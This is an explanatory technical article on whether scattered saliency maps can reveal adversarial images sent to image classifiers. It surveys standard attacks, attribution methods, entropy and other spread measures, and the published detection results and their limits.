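# Diffuse saliency maps as a sign of adversarial images

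## Adversarial images, saliency maps and the proposed test

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered to make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to see. A saliency map is an array of scores for how much each pixel or region contributed to the classifier's output, and it can be plotted over the picture as a heatmap. Since 2018, several research groups have reported that the high scores tend to fall on the object in clean images, those not altered to mislead the model, but tend to scatter over largely unrelated regions in adversarial images. If this difference is reliable, a scattered map could be a sign that someone has tampered with the image.

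Yap, Xu and Prabhu state the claim most directly in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*. They say that the map of an ordinary photograph is intense over the main subject, while the map of an attacked one covers "wider, less focused regions". Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, reported that successful attacks leave a map that is "deviated and scattered". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, started from the broader premise that when a model gives a wrong answer, its saliency map is wrong too. The test that Yap and colleagues propose is appealing partly because it needs one extra backward pass through the network and no retraining or advance knowledge of the attack.

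### Adversarial images and how attackers make them

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish two goals. A targeted attack must produce an image $x'$, close to the original $x$, that the model puts in one particular wrong class $t$. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. "Close" needs a measure, and three are in common use. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change:

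- $L_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$ is the largest change to any single value. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget may alter every pixel, so long as no value moves by more than the budget.
- $L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$ is the total squared change, under a square root.
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels altered, however large the alteration to each.

These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Inception v3, a widely used classifier, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. Shifting every number by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, produces an image that looks identical to the original, with an $L_\infty$ of 0.004, an $L_2$ of about 2.0 and an $L_0$ of 89,401. Changing one colour value of one pixel from zero to its maximum gives a value of 1 on all three measures. The invisible change is therefore larger by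 $L_2$ and $L_0$ but smaller by $L_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images with changes this small, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such tiny changes suffice. If a model computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ over $n$ inputs, adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to the image raises the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. No input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

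Yap and colleagues reason that because an adversarial image has many small changes all over it, its saliency map should be scattered too. This is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow. A network could just as well add up changes from across the whole image into strong evidence for one feature in one place, and the map would then be compact.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the linear argument turned into an attack. It takes a single step:

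$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss that the model's training minimised, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the correct label. Each value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$ (unless its gradient is zero), in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

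Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

with a smaller step $\alpha$ and a projection $\Pi$ that pulls the image back inside the allowed set $\mathcal S$ of changes whenever it strays out. Attackers commonly start from several random points in that set and keep the best result. Some authors call the iterated attack BIM, the basic iterative method. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, so a detector that has faced only FGSM has had an easy examination.

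FGSM and PGD spend a fixed budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where the $Z_i$ are the model's raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities, and $c$ balances the size of the change against its success. The setting $\kappa$ matters a good deal for detection. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack gains nothing by going further once the target class draws level, which leaves the image close to the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. With a larger $\kappa$ it carries on until class $t$ leads by that margin. This is a high-confidence attack, and a detector that works by noticing images near the boundary may miss it.

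Three more attacks recur in the experiments. DeepFool, an untargeted attack, treats the network as linear around the current image, steps towards the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the class changes. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, aims for a small $L_0$. It uses a saliency map to find the pixels that would most help the target class and alters them greedily, a few at a time. This map is part of the attack and is unrelated to detection. The Boundary attack needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and takes a random walk along the decision boundary towards the original. In the terminology of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, Boundary is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker can query the model but has no inside knowledge of it. The others are white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the model.

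Some attacks make no attempt to hide the change to the image. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) trained a visible sticker to produce a chosen class over many random images, positions, sizes and rotations. A classifier labelled a photographed banana "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence after they placed the sticker on the table. They designed the patch to be "extremely salient" to the network, more so than any real object nearby. Such a patch seems likely to concentrate saliency in one spot, whereas the proposed warning sign is a diffuse map.

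### Four ways to compute a saliency map

*SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a survey and test of explanation methods in computer security, divides methods that score input features into those that use the model's gradients and those that alter the input and observe the output. A saliency map explains the model's score $F_c(x)$ for a class $c$ on an input $x$, where $c$ is normally the class the model has just predicted. For an adversarial image, that class is wrong. If the model misclassifies a banana as a toaster, for example, the map shows what supported "toaster" but not what supported "banana".

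The input gradient is the simplest. For the pixel at position $(i,j)$, with colour channels $k$, Yap and colleagues take

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|,$$

the largest effect that a tiny change to any of the pixel's three colour values would have on the score. One backward pass gives the whole map, at full resolution.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image. Integrated gradients averages over a path instead, from a baseline $x^0$ (often a black image) to the actual one:

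$$M_i = (x_i - x_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(x^0 + a(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

Software approximates the integral with tens of gradient evaluations. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline.

Grad-CAM works inside the network. A late layer of a convolutional classifier holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record how strongly some learned pattern appears at each location. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

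$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

with $N$ the number of cells in a grid. The result is coarse. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues on Inception v3 it was an 8 by 8 grid, so 64 cells had to stand for the whole photograph. Scatter at a finer scale than that cannot show up in such a map at all.

Leave-one-out attribution belongs to the other family. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, define it as

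$$M_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)}),$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with feature $i$ set to a reference value such as zero. A feature here is a pixel or one of its colour values. The method needs no access to gradients, but it is slow: a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and masking each separately takes 3,072 runs of the model on top of the first. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a relative of the procedure, which slides a mask across the image and scores the entropy of the model's confidence.

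The four methods can give very different maps for the same model and image. For example, a toy model with two pixels might have the score $F = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. For an image with both pixels at 1, the input gradient is zero at both pixels, since a small change to either leaves the score at 1. Leave-one-out also gives zero for both, because either pixel alone keeps the score at 1. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives each pixel a half. Any claim that an image's saliency map is diffuse therefore has to name the method.

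A related worry is that these maps may not show what the model relied on. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, argue that a plausible heatmap is not enough, and that the proper check is to mask or restore regions and see how the output changes. They criticize gradient methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, for not directly measuring this cause and effect. The problem is less serious for detection, because a map that misrepresents what the model relied on could still separate attacked images from clean ones if it does so differently in the two cases. However, it would weaken the usual explanation of why the test should work.

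"Attention" is used in two senses, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. Wu and colleagues use "attention map" throughout to mean the output of Grad-CAM. In a transformer, a newer type of network that cuts an image into patches, attention weights are numbers that the model computes to mix information between the patches. *DetectViT* (2026) uses "diffuse attention" in this second sense, and for a different threat, backdoors, where an attacker who has interfered with training can later set off an error with a planted trigger.

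### From a map to an alarm

A detector based on saliency maps reduces the map of an image $x$ to a single number $s(x)$, such as its entropy, and flags the image if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one is not very informative on its own.

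AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one (ties count half), so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it includes thresholds that nobody would choose. For example, Yang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.958 for their detector against Carlini-Wagner attacks on a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The detector caught 88% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, 66% at 5%, and only 7% at 1%.

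Low false positive rates matter because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are adversarial and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 4,995. Of 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1.9%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of images is adversarial,

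$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

For even half of the alarms to be real at this base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1%. Published experiments rarely use such a low base rate. Yang and colleagues tested on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 clean images they came from, and in that mixture 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A test of that size can barely measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would amount to one clean image.

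The true base rate depends on where the detector is used, and there is little data on it. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. At that rate, about 2%, the detector in the example would produce 95 real alarms and 225 false ones from those samples. That could be tolerable if a person reviews each case, but much less so if an alarm shuts something down.

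### What the claim requires

A diffuse map is a usable sign of attack only if five separate claims are true, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

1. Attacks change the saliency map. An experimenter can check this by comparing the map of an image before and after the attack. It is probably the easiest of the five to establish, and it does little for a detector by itself, because a detector in service receives one image and has no original to compare it with.

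2. The change is a spread. Imagine a map with four regions and all the saliency in the first: (1, 0, 0, 0). An attack that turns it into (0, 0, 0, 1) has displaced the saliency without making it any more diffuse, whereas (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) is a genuine spread. The phrase "deviated and scattered" covers both. Wu and colleagues measured the deviation, but they illustrated the scattering with example pictures and left its further study for later. Yang and colleagues measure something else again, how much the importance scores differ from one another wherever in the image they lie.

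3. The spread stands out from the ordinary variation among clean images. A close-up of one bird and a photograph of a crowded market will hardly have equally compact maps, attack or no attack. The useful comparison is the one in *ExAD* (2021), which sets the map of an image wrongly classed as a shirt beside the map of a real shirt. Ordinary mistakes are a further difficulty. Inception v3 classified 38,245 of 50,000 ImageNet photographs correctly in the tests of Wu and colleagues, which leaves nearly a quarter of clean images misclassified. If wrong answers in general come with wrong-looking maps, as Zhang and colleagues suppose, the test would flag many of those too. Experiments like that of Yang and colleagues, which start from correctly classified images only, cannot reveal the problem.

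4. The pattern holds across attacks and models, and also across datasets and saliency methods. FGSM alters practically every pixel, JSMA a handful, and a patch one region, so there is no strong reason to expect the same map from all of them. Bhusal and colleagues found a difference between clean and attacked images with plain gradients that they could not find with integrated gradients. And real attackers may use none of the standard methods: in the phishing study they had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images.

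5. The signal survives an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the detector and tries to fool it together with the classifier. Such a person can look for an image that is misclassified and has a compact map. *ExAD* warns that a defence resting on a single explanation method may not withstand this, since other researchers have shown how to steer an explanation towards a map of the attacker's choosing. The general record is poor as well. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and cites later work showing that detection is as hard as building a classifier that resists the attacks in the first place.

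## Spread over the image, measured by entropy

In its plainest sense, a diffuse map is one whose saliency covers much of the picture. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, put a number on this by treating the map as a probability distribution. They divide the absolute score of each pixel by the total,

$$p_i = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j |M_j|},$$

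so that the shares sum to one, and then take the Shannon entropy of the shares,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Bhatt and colleagues used natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the entropy in bits. The entropy is zero when one pixel has all the saliency, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 N$, when all $N$ pixels have equal shares. Bhatt and colleagues were interested in explanations that a person can take in, rather than in attacks, and an explanation that involves every pixel is hard to read.

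Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them. If a map divides its saliency equally among $k$ pixels and gives none to the rest, then $H = \log_2 k$ and $2^H = k$. For an uneven map, $2^H$ is the number of equally salient pixels that would have the same entropy, or an effective number of pixels. Here are five maps on a grid of 4 by 4 cells:

| Map | Entropy (bits) | Effective cells | Gini index |
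|---|---|---|---|
| All saliency in one cell | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Equal saliency in the four central cells | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Equal saliency in the four corner cells | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Half in one cell, the rest shared equally by the other 15 | 2.95 | 7.7 | 0.44 |
| Equal saliency in all 16 cells | 4 | 16 | 0 |

The central block and the four corners have the same entropy, although the block is compact and the corners are as scattered as four cells can be. Entropy depends only on how much of the image is active, not on which pixels are neighbours. *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability* (2020) makes this point and adds a separate measure of how compact the active region is. So a rise in entropy is evidence that the map covers more of the image, but a map can break into scattered pieces without its entropy rising.

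The fourth map would look like one bright spot to most people, but its effective size is almost half the grid because the faint background adds up over many cells. This matters for input-gradient maps, which often have faint speckle nearly everywhere.

The last column of the table gives a common alternative, the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(N)}$, it is

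$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_{(k)}\,\frac{N - k + \tfrac12}{N}.$$

Unlike entropy, the Gini index rises as saliency becomes more concentrated. It is 0 when the saliency is perfectly even and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses it to compare models trained in different ways, and *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) uses it to study networks after pruning, which removes some of their connections. Like entropy, the index ignores the position of the pixels, because its formula starts by sorting the scores.

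Entropies of maps with different resolutions are not directly comparable, so Crum, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *Explain To Me*, divide each entropy by its maximum, $\log_2 N$ for a map with $N$ cells. This puts every map on a scale from 0 to 1. They also measure Grad-CAM maps at their original size of 7 by 7 cells, before software enlarges them to fit the photograph. Copying each cell into a block of 32 by 32 pixels would add exactly 10 bits to the entropy without adding any information.

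### The test that Yap and colleagues proposed

Yap and colleagues appear to have been the first, in 2019, to propose flagging an image when the entropy of its whole saliency map is high. They used input gradients as the saliency maps for SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, on validation photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Their targeted attack changed the image step by step to raise the score of a chosen wrong class, and stopped as soon as the network predicted that class. Their other attack was FGSM, at two strengths.

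| Images | Mean entropy (bits) | Effective pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.27 | 39,500 | 79% |
| Targeted attack | 15.46 | 45,100 | 90% |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 15.50 | 46,300 | 92% |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 15.51 | 46,700 | 93% |

The entropies come from Yap and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from them and assume maps of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet classifiers, which gives 50,176 pixels and a maximum entropy of 15.61 bits. They do not state the map size. If the maps were 227 by 227, the shares would be about two percentage points lower.

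All three attacks moved the mean in the predicted direction, but the clean maps were already spread out. By this measure, the typical clean map covers 79% of the image, although Yap and colleagues describe clean maps as precise over small areas, and their example pictures may well look that way. The maps probably have a bright spot on a faint background, as in the small grid, so entropy mostly measures the background. An attack raises the coverage from 79% to about 90%, which is a much smaller contrast than the one between a map focused on the subject and a map scattered all over the picture.

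Whether a difference of 0.2 bits is useful depends on how much entropy varies from one photograph to the next, and Yap and colleagues report only means. Suppose that the entropies of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal standard deviation $\sigma$, with centres 0.23 bits apart, as for the weaker FGSM attack. The AUC would be

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.23}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right),$$

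where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ this comes to 0.95, which would be a respectable detector. With $\sigma = 0.25$ it is 0.74. (This is only a rough guide, since real curves cannot be bell-shaped so close to a ceiling of 15.61.) The same four means are compatible with a good test and with a poor one. Without variances, error rates or a curve of detections against false alarms, they don't show that anyone could sort single images this way.

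The strength of the FGSM attacks is another reason for caution. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 shifts every value by about 25 of 255 levels, which is far more than an attacker needs and probably visible. Yap and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, so some of the extra entropy may come from graininess that would be there even if the network still classified the image correctly.

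### What the 15.27 bits measure

All of this assumes that Yap and colleagues computed the entropy of shares, as Bhatt and colleagues do, but Yap and colleagues' text is ambiguous. It defines $p_i$ as "the probability of pixels of value i", which, read literally, means the entropy of a histogram that counts how many pixels have each value. The two quantities can move in opposite directions. A perfectly even map has the highest possible entropy of shares, but its histogram entropy is zero because every pixel has the same value. Crum and colleagues say explicitly that they avoid binning the values for their own measure.

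An ordinary histogram with 256 grey levels can be ruled out, since its entropy cannot exceed 8 bits. A histogram of the exact decimal values cannot. Nearly every pixel in a gradient map has a value of its own, so the result would also lie close to 15.61. It would fall short mainly because some pixels share a value, most likely zero. If a share $z$ of the pixels have the same value and all the others differ, the entropy is

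$$H = (1-z)\log_2 N + z\log_2\frac1z.$$

For a 224 by 224 map, an entropy of 15.27 bits corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.2%, and the entropies for the three attacks correspond to a $z$ between 1.1% and 1.6%. On this reading, the entropies differ only because attacked images had fewer pixels with a gradient of exactly zero, and the experiment would not show how the rest of the saliency was distributed.

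Yap and colleagues' explanation of the rise doesn't settle which reading of the entropy is right. They argue that encoding many small perturbations takes more bits, which concerns the content of the altered image more than where the network found its evidence. The reading in terms of shares fits their description of attacked maps better and is the natural one for a test of spread, but the effective pixel counts depend on that reading being correct.

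### An earlier test with local entropy

A closely related, slightly older test has much better evidence supporting it. At a workshop in September 2018, Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann reported in *Trace and detect adversarial attacks on CNNs using feature response maps* that adversarial images produce a "broader feature response" than clean ones. They used guided backpropagation to trace the activity of the entire last convolutional layer back through the network to the pixels, whereas an ordinary saliency map starts from the score of one class.

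Another entropy measure divides the map into patches of 3 by 3 pixels, computes a histogram entropy within each, and averages over all patches. Each patch contributes between 0 bits, when all nine pixels have the same value, and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, when all nine differ. Blank regions therefore lower the average and speckled regions raise it, so the result partly tracks how much of the image is active. It also measures texture, since a broad, smooth glow would score low and fine speckle over the same area would score high.

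Amirian and colleagues tested this on VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, with about 50,000 ImageNet images for each of four attacks and 4,013 for the slower Boundary attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected 95.4% of FGSM images, 93.6% of DeepFool images, 93.4% of Boundary images and 91.7% of images with a single altered pixel. The average AUC was 0.990. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, that false positive rate would still produce about ten false alarms for every adversarial image detected, but the result is far stronger than a comparison of means.

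The description suggests that the clean set was the whole validation set. If so, it included photographs that VGG19 misclassifies without any attack. A 1% false positive rate would mean that the method flags hardly any of these as attacks, which is a strength.

The single-pixel result is harder to understand. That attack leaves every other pixel unchanged, so there is no added graininess to detect, and the map does not depend on which class the network finally chose. It is surprising that so small a change would add texture across the whole map almost as reliably as FGSM does. The attack also succeeded on only 62% of images, and Amirian and colleagues do not make clear whether their detection rates include the failures. They report no test with harmless noise, or with clean images processed the same way as the attacked ones. Either test would help rule out that the detector picks up a difference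 in how they prepared the two sets.

### Clean images with diffuse maps

A threshold on spread raises a false alarm whenever a clean image has a broad map. Crum and colleagues give some of the few published figures on how often that might happen. They trained DenseNet and ResNet classifiers to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones, and computed the entropy of Grad-CAM maps for 4,000 images of each kind. None of the images were adversarial. Depending on the model and its training, the mean entropy was between 0.81 and 0.89 of the maximum, or 24 to 32 effective cells out of 49.

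The standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.11 on the same scale. In the conventionally trained DenseNet, a face one standard deviation above the mean had a map that covered the equivalent of 47 of the 49 cells, so an attack could hardly make it broader. The shift that Yap and colleagues found for the weaker FGSM attack is about 0.015 of the maximum. The two figures come from different saliency methods, and fine gradient maps may well vary less than coarse Grad-CAM maps. The classifiers behind the Grad-CAM maps were also poor at their task, with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.68, and a weak model may have unusually diffuse maps. Still, if gradient maps vary by a similar amount, entropy would be nearly useless for single images.

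The normal range also depends on the model. *RGC* (2025) reports normalised Grad-CAM entropy for six classifiers of radio galaxies, all on the same 2,060 labelled sources. Nearly all of one model's maps were concentrated in a narrow region, while two other models had much more diffuse maps. A threshold suited to the first model would flag ordinary images if applied to the other two. The study also notes that low entropy doesn't guarantee a sensible focus, since a compact blob unrelated to the galaxy's shape also has low entropy.

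Ordinary mistakes are probably a more serious source of false alarms than ordinary variation. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) describes two networks that classify brain scans with about 96% accuracy. Their saliency maps lay on the lesion when they diagnosed a tumour correctly and confidently, but tended to scatter across the scan or shift away from the lesion when they made errors. *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a plant disease classifier. For some misclassified leaves, the map was faint and spread over the whole surface; for others, it was concentrated on a patch that resembled the symptoms of a different disease. Both studies inspected the maps by eye rather than measuring them, so they don't establish how common the pattern is.

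These studies nonetheless describe scattered maps, the supposed sign of an attack, in images that nobody attacked. For the brain-scan errors, the network's probabilities were also spread over several classes, which might help distinguish them from high-confidence attacks, where the probability is concentrated on one class. A scattered map together with a confident answer might therefore be more suspicious than a scattered map alone, but none of these studies tests that combination.

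Unfamiliar images cause the same problem. *GAIA* (2023) reports that a classifier trained on ImageNet gives reasonable maps for ImageNet photographs but meaningless ones for pictures of plants and animals outside its classes. The method examines the gradients of the class score with respect to the network's feature maps. Many of these gradients are exactly zero for familiar images, but far fewer are for unfamiliar ones, and the attribution becomes dense and messy. One version of the detector measures the share of nonzero gradients in each channel and combines the results into a single score. Compared with advanced earlier methods, it cut the average false positive rate at a 95% detection rate by 23% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and by 45% for CIFAR-100.

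This complicates the proposed test because *GAIA* uses much the same sign to detect images that don't belong to any class the classifier knows. If Yap and colleagues did compute a histogram of exact values, the two methods are even more alike, since their entropy would then also rise as zero gradients disappear. A dense map could therefore mean an attack or an unaltered photograph of, say, a beetle the classifier wasn't trained to recognize. The difference hardly matters when the goal is to flag images for a second look, but it matters a good deal if the alarm is supposed to be evidence of tampering.

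A diffuse map does not imply a classification error either. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) shows a transformer only a few small regions of each photograph and records how soon it finds the right class. Some images with high-entropy maps needed very few regions, although higher entropy was expected to mean that the model had to see more of the picture. These were maps of attention weights, so the result is at most suggestive for saliency maps.

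### Gaussian noise and adversarial noise

Harmless disturbances can change a map considerably. Crum and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity for their four model configurations ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. NRTK's *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation* simulates slight sensor jitter in only two small photographs, using a vision transformer. The mildest setting reduced the correlation with the original map to 0.03 for a cat and 0.44 for a ship. According to the accompanying discussion, entropy rises with jitter up to a point, but the published table has no valid entropy values to support this.

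A detector therefore needs to separate adversarial noise from noise in general. Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*. They attacked VGG-16, a network closely related to VGG19, with DLFuzz, which searches for small changes that mislead a network and activate many of its neurons at once. For each adversarial perturbation, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation and added it to the same original photograph. They then made a Grad-CAM map at every convolutional layer and computed its cosine similarity to the map of the original.

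Both kinds of noise altered the maps, but adversarial noise altered them more, especially in two of the deeper layers. The effect of an attack is therefore not just that of adding noise. However, cosine similarity also falls when saliency moves without spreading, so this result is not evidence that the maps became broader.

The effect is also weaker than it first appears. Renkhoff and colleagues call a layer "compromised" if its map deviates by more than the median deviation under Gaussian noise, so half of the images with Gaussian noise exceed the threshold by definition. For adversarial images, the chance of exceeding it was about 40% at the lowest strength and up to 80% at others. The 40% is below the 50% for harmless noise, and even 80% is well short of a clean separation.

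In a follow-up, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, turned the deviation into a detector, found it unreliable and designed a second one. NoiseCAM subtracts one kind of saliency map from another at an early layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activity of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $g^k_{ij}$ the gradient of the class score there, and $w_k$ a single weight for the whole feature map. The noise map is

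$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \big(w_k - \max(0, g^k_{ij})\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The single weight applies equally to every active position in a feature map, including positions that the perturbation has activated. The position-by-position gradients mainly keep the object's fine detail. Tan and colleagues reason that the difference between the two should isolate the perturbation. A clustering algorithm then groups the remaining active points, and the detector flags the image if there are more than three clusters.

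Counting clusters comes closer to the everyday meaning of "scattered" than entropy does. It would flag five separate patches but not one patch of the same total area. In Tan and colleagues' example, the attack caused a photograph of a space shuttle to be classified as a "lampshade". The noise map for the attacked photograph is full of highlighted points, while the maps for the original and for the version with Gaussian noise are blank.

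Across the test set, NoiseCAM had higher overall accuracy than the deviation method and caught more attacks, but it also raised more false alarms (a lower true negative rate). The false alarms are hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' statement that the method does not respond to Gaussian noise, and they suggest that the maps are not always as blank as those in the example. DLFuzz found a successful attack for only 48% of the 5,000 photographs, so the detector was tested only on attacks against the more vulnerable half.

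Gaussian noise rarely changed the network's answer, so the experiment mostly compares noisy images that the network gets wrong with noisy images that it gets right. Given the results for brain scans and leaves, some of the difference between the maps could come from the wrong answer rather than the attack. The right control would be photographs that the network misclassifies because of noise or blur alone, but neither study isolates that group.

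### Entropy of the network's activations

A few detectors measure entropy inside the network without computing a saliency map at all, and it is easy to take their results as support for the saliency test. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), a study of single perturbations that work on many different images, gives one definition. For a layer whose neurons have activations $a_1, \dots, a_d$, it sets

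$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The sum runs over neurons instead of pixels. The formula involves no class score or gradient, so it measures how evenly activity is spread across the layer, not what the prediction depended on. In a photograph of a crowded street, for example, neurons may be active everywhere while the score for "traffic light" depends on one small corner, so the activations are diffuse even though the saliency map is compact.

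Nazeri and Hafez (2025), in *Entropy-Based Non-Invasive Reliability Monitoring of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether activation entropy could be used to detect adversarial images on VGG-16. Adversarial images shifted the entropy by 7% in the early convolutional layers, and the detector reached 90% accuracy with false positive and false negative rates below 20%. They also describe the clean and adversarial distributions as completely separate. If that held for single images, one threshold would make no errors, so it presumably applies to some average or to particular layers. Because early layers respond to edges and fine texture, the shift could reflect the added pattern in the pixels without any change in which part of the image determined the classification.

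## Saliency that moves away from the object

An attack can also shift saliency from one part of the picture to another. If the map stays equally compact, its entropy doesn't change, so displacement needs a measure that compares positions. The usual choice is intersection over union (IoU). An experimenter takes the $k$ highest-scoring cells of the map before the attack, a set $A$, and the $k$ highest-scoring cells afterwards, a set $B$, and computes

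$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{m}{2k-m},$$

where $m$ is the number of cells that the two sets share. The result is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It falls quickly: two sets that share half of their cells score only 1/3.

Here are four maps of a picture divided into a row of eight cells:

| Map | Saliency in each cell (%) | Effective cells | IoU with the clean map (top 2 cells) | Centre of mass |
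|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40, 40, 20, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Moved | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 20, 40, 40 | 2.9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Spread | 20, 20, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 7.6 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Moved and spread | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 7.6 | 0 | 5.1 |

The moved map is as compact as the clean one, but its top cells are at the other end of the picture. In the spread map, the original two cells still score highest, but all the others now have some saliency too. IoU detects only the movement, and the effective number of cells detects only the spread. The centre of mass, which is the average position weighted by saliency, responds to both. It shifts by two cells in the spread map because spreading saliency evenly pulls the centre towards the middle of the picture.

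Both kinds of change seem to occur in real networks. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) attacked a ResNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted gradient maps using guided backpropagation. Their evidence is a handful of pictures, in which PGD made the saliency more diffuse around the object. When the attack changed a few pixels strongly, the saliency moved to those pixels without becoming diffuse.

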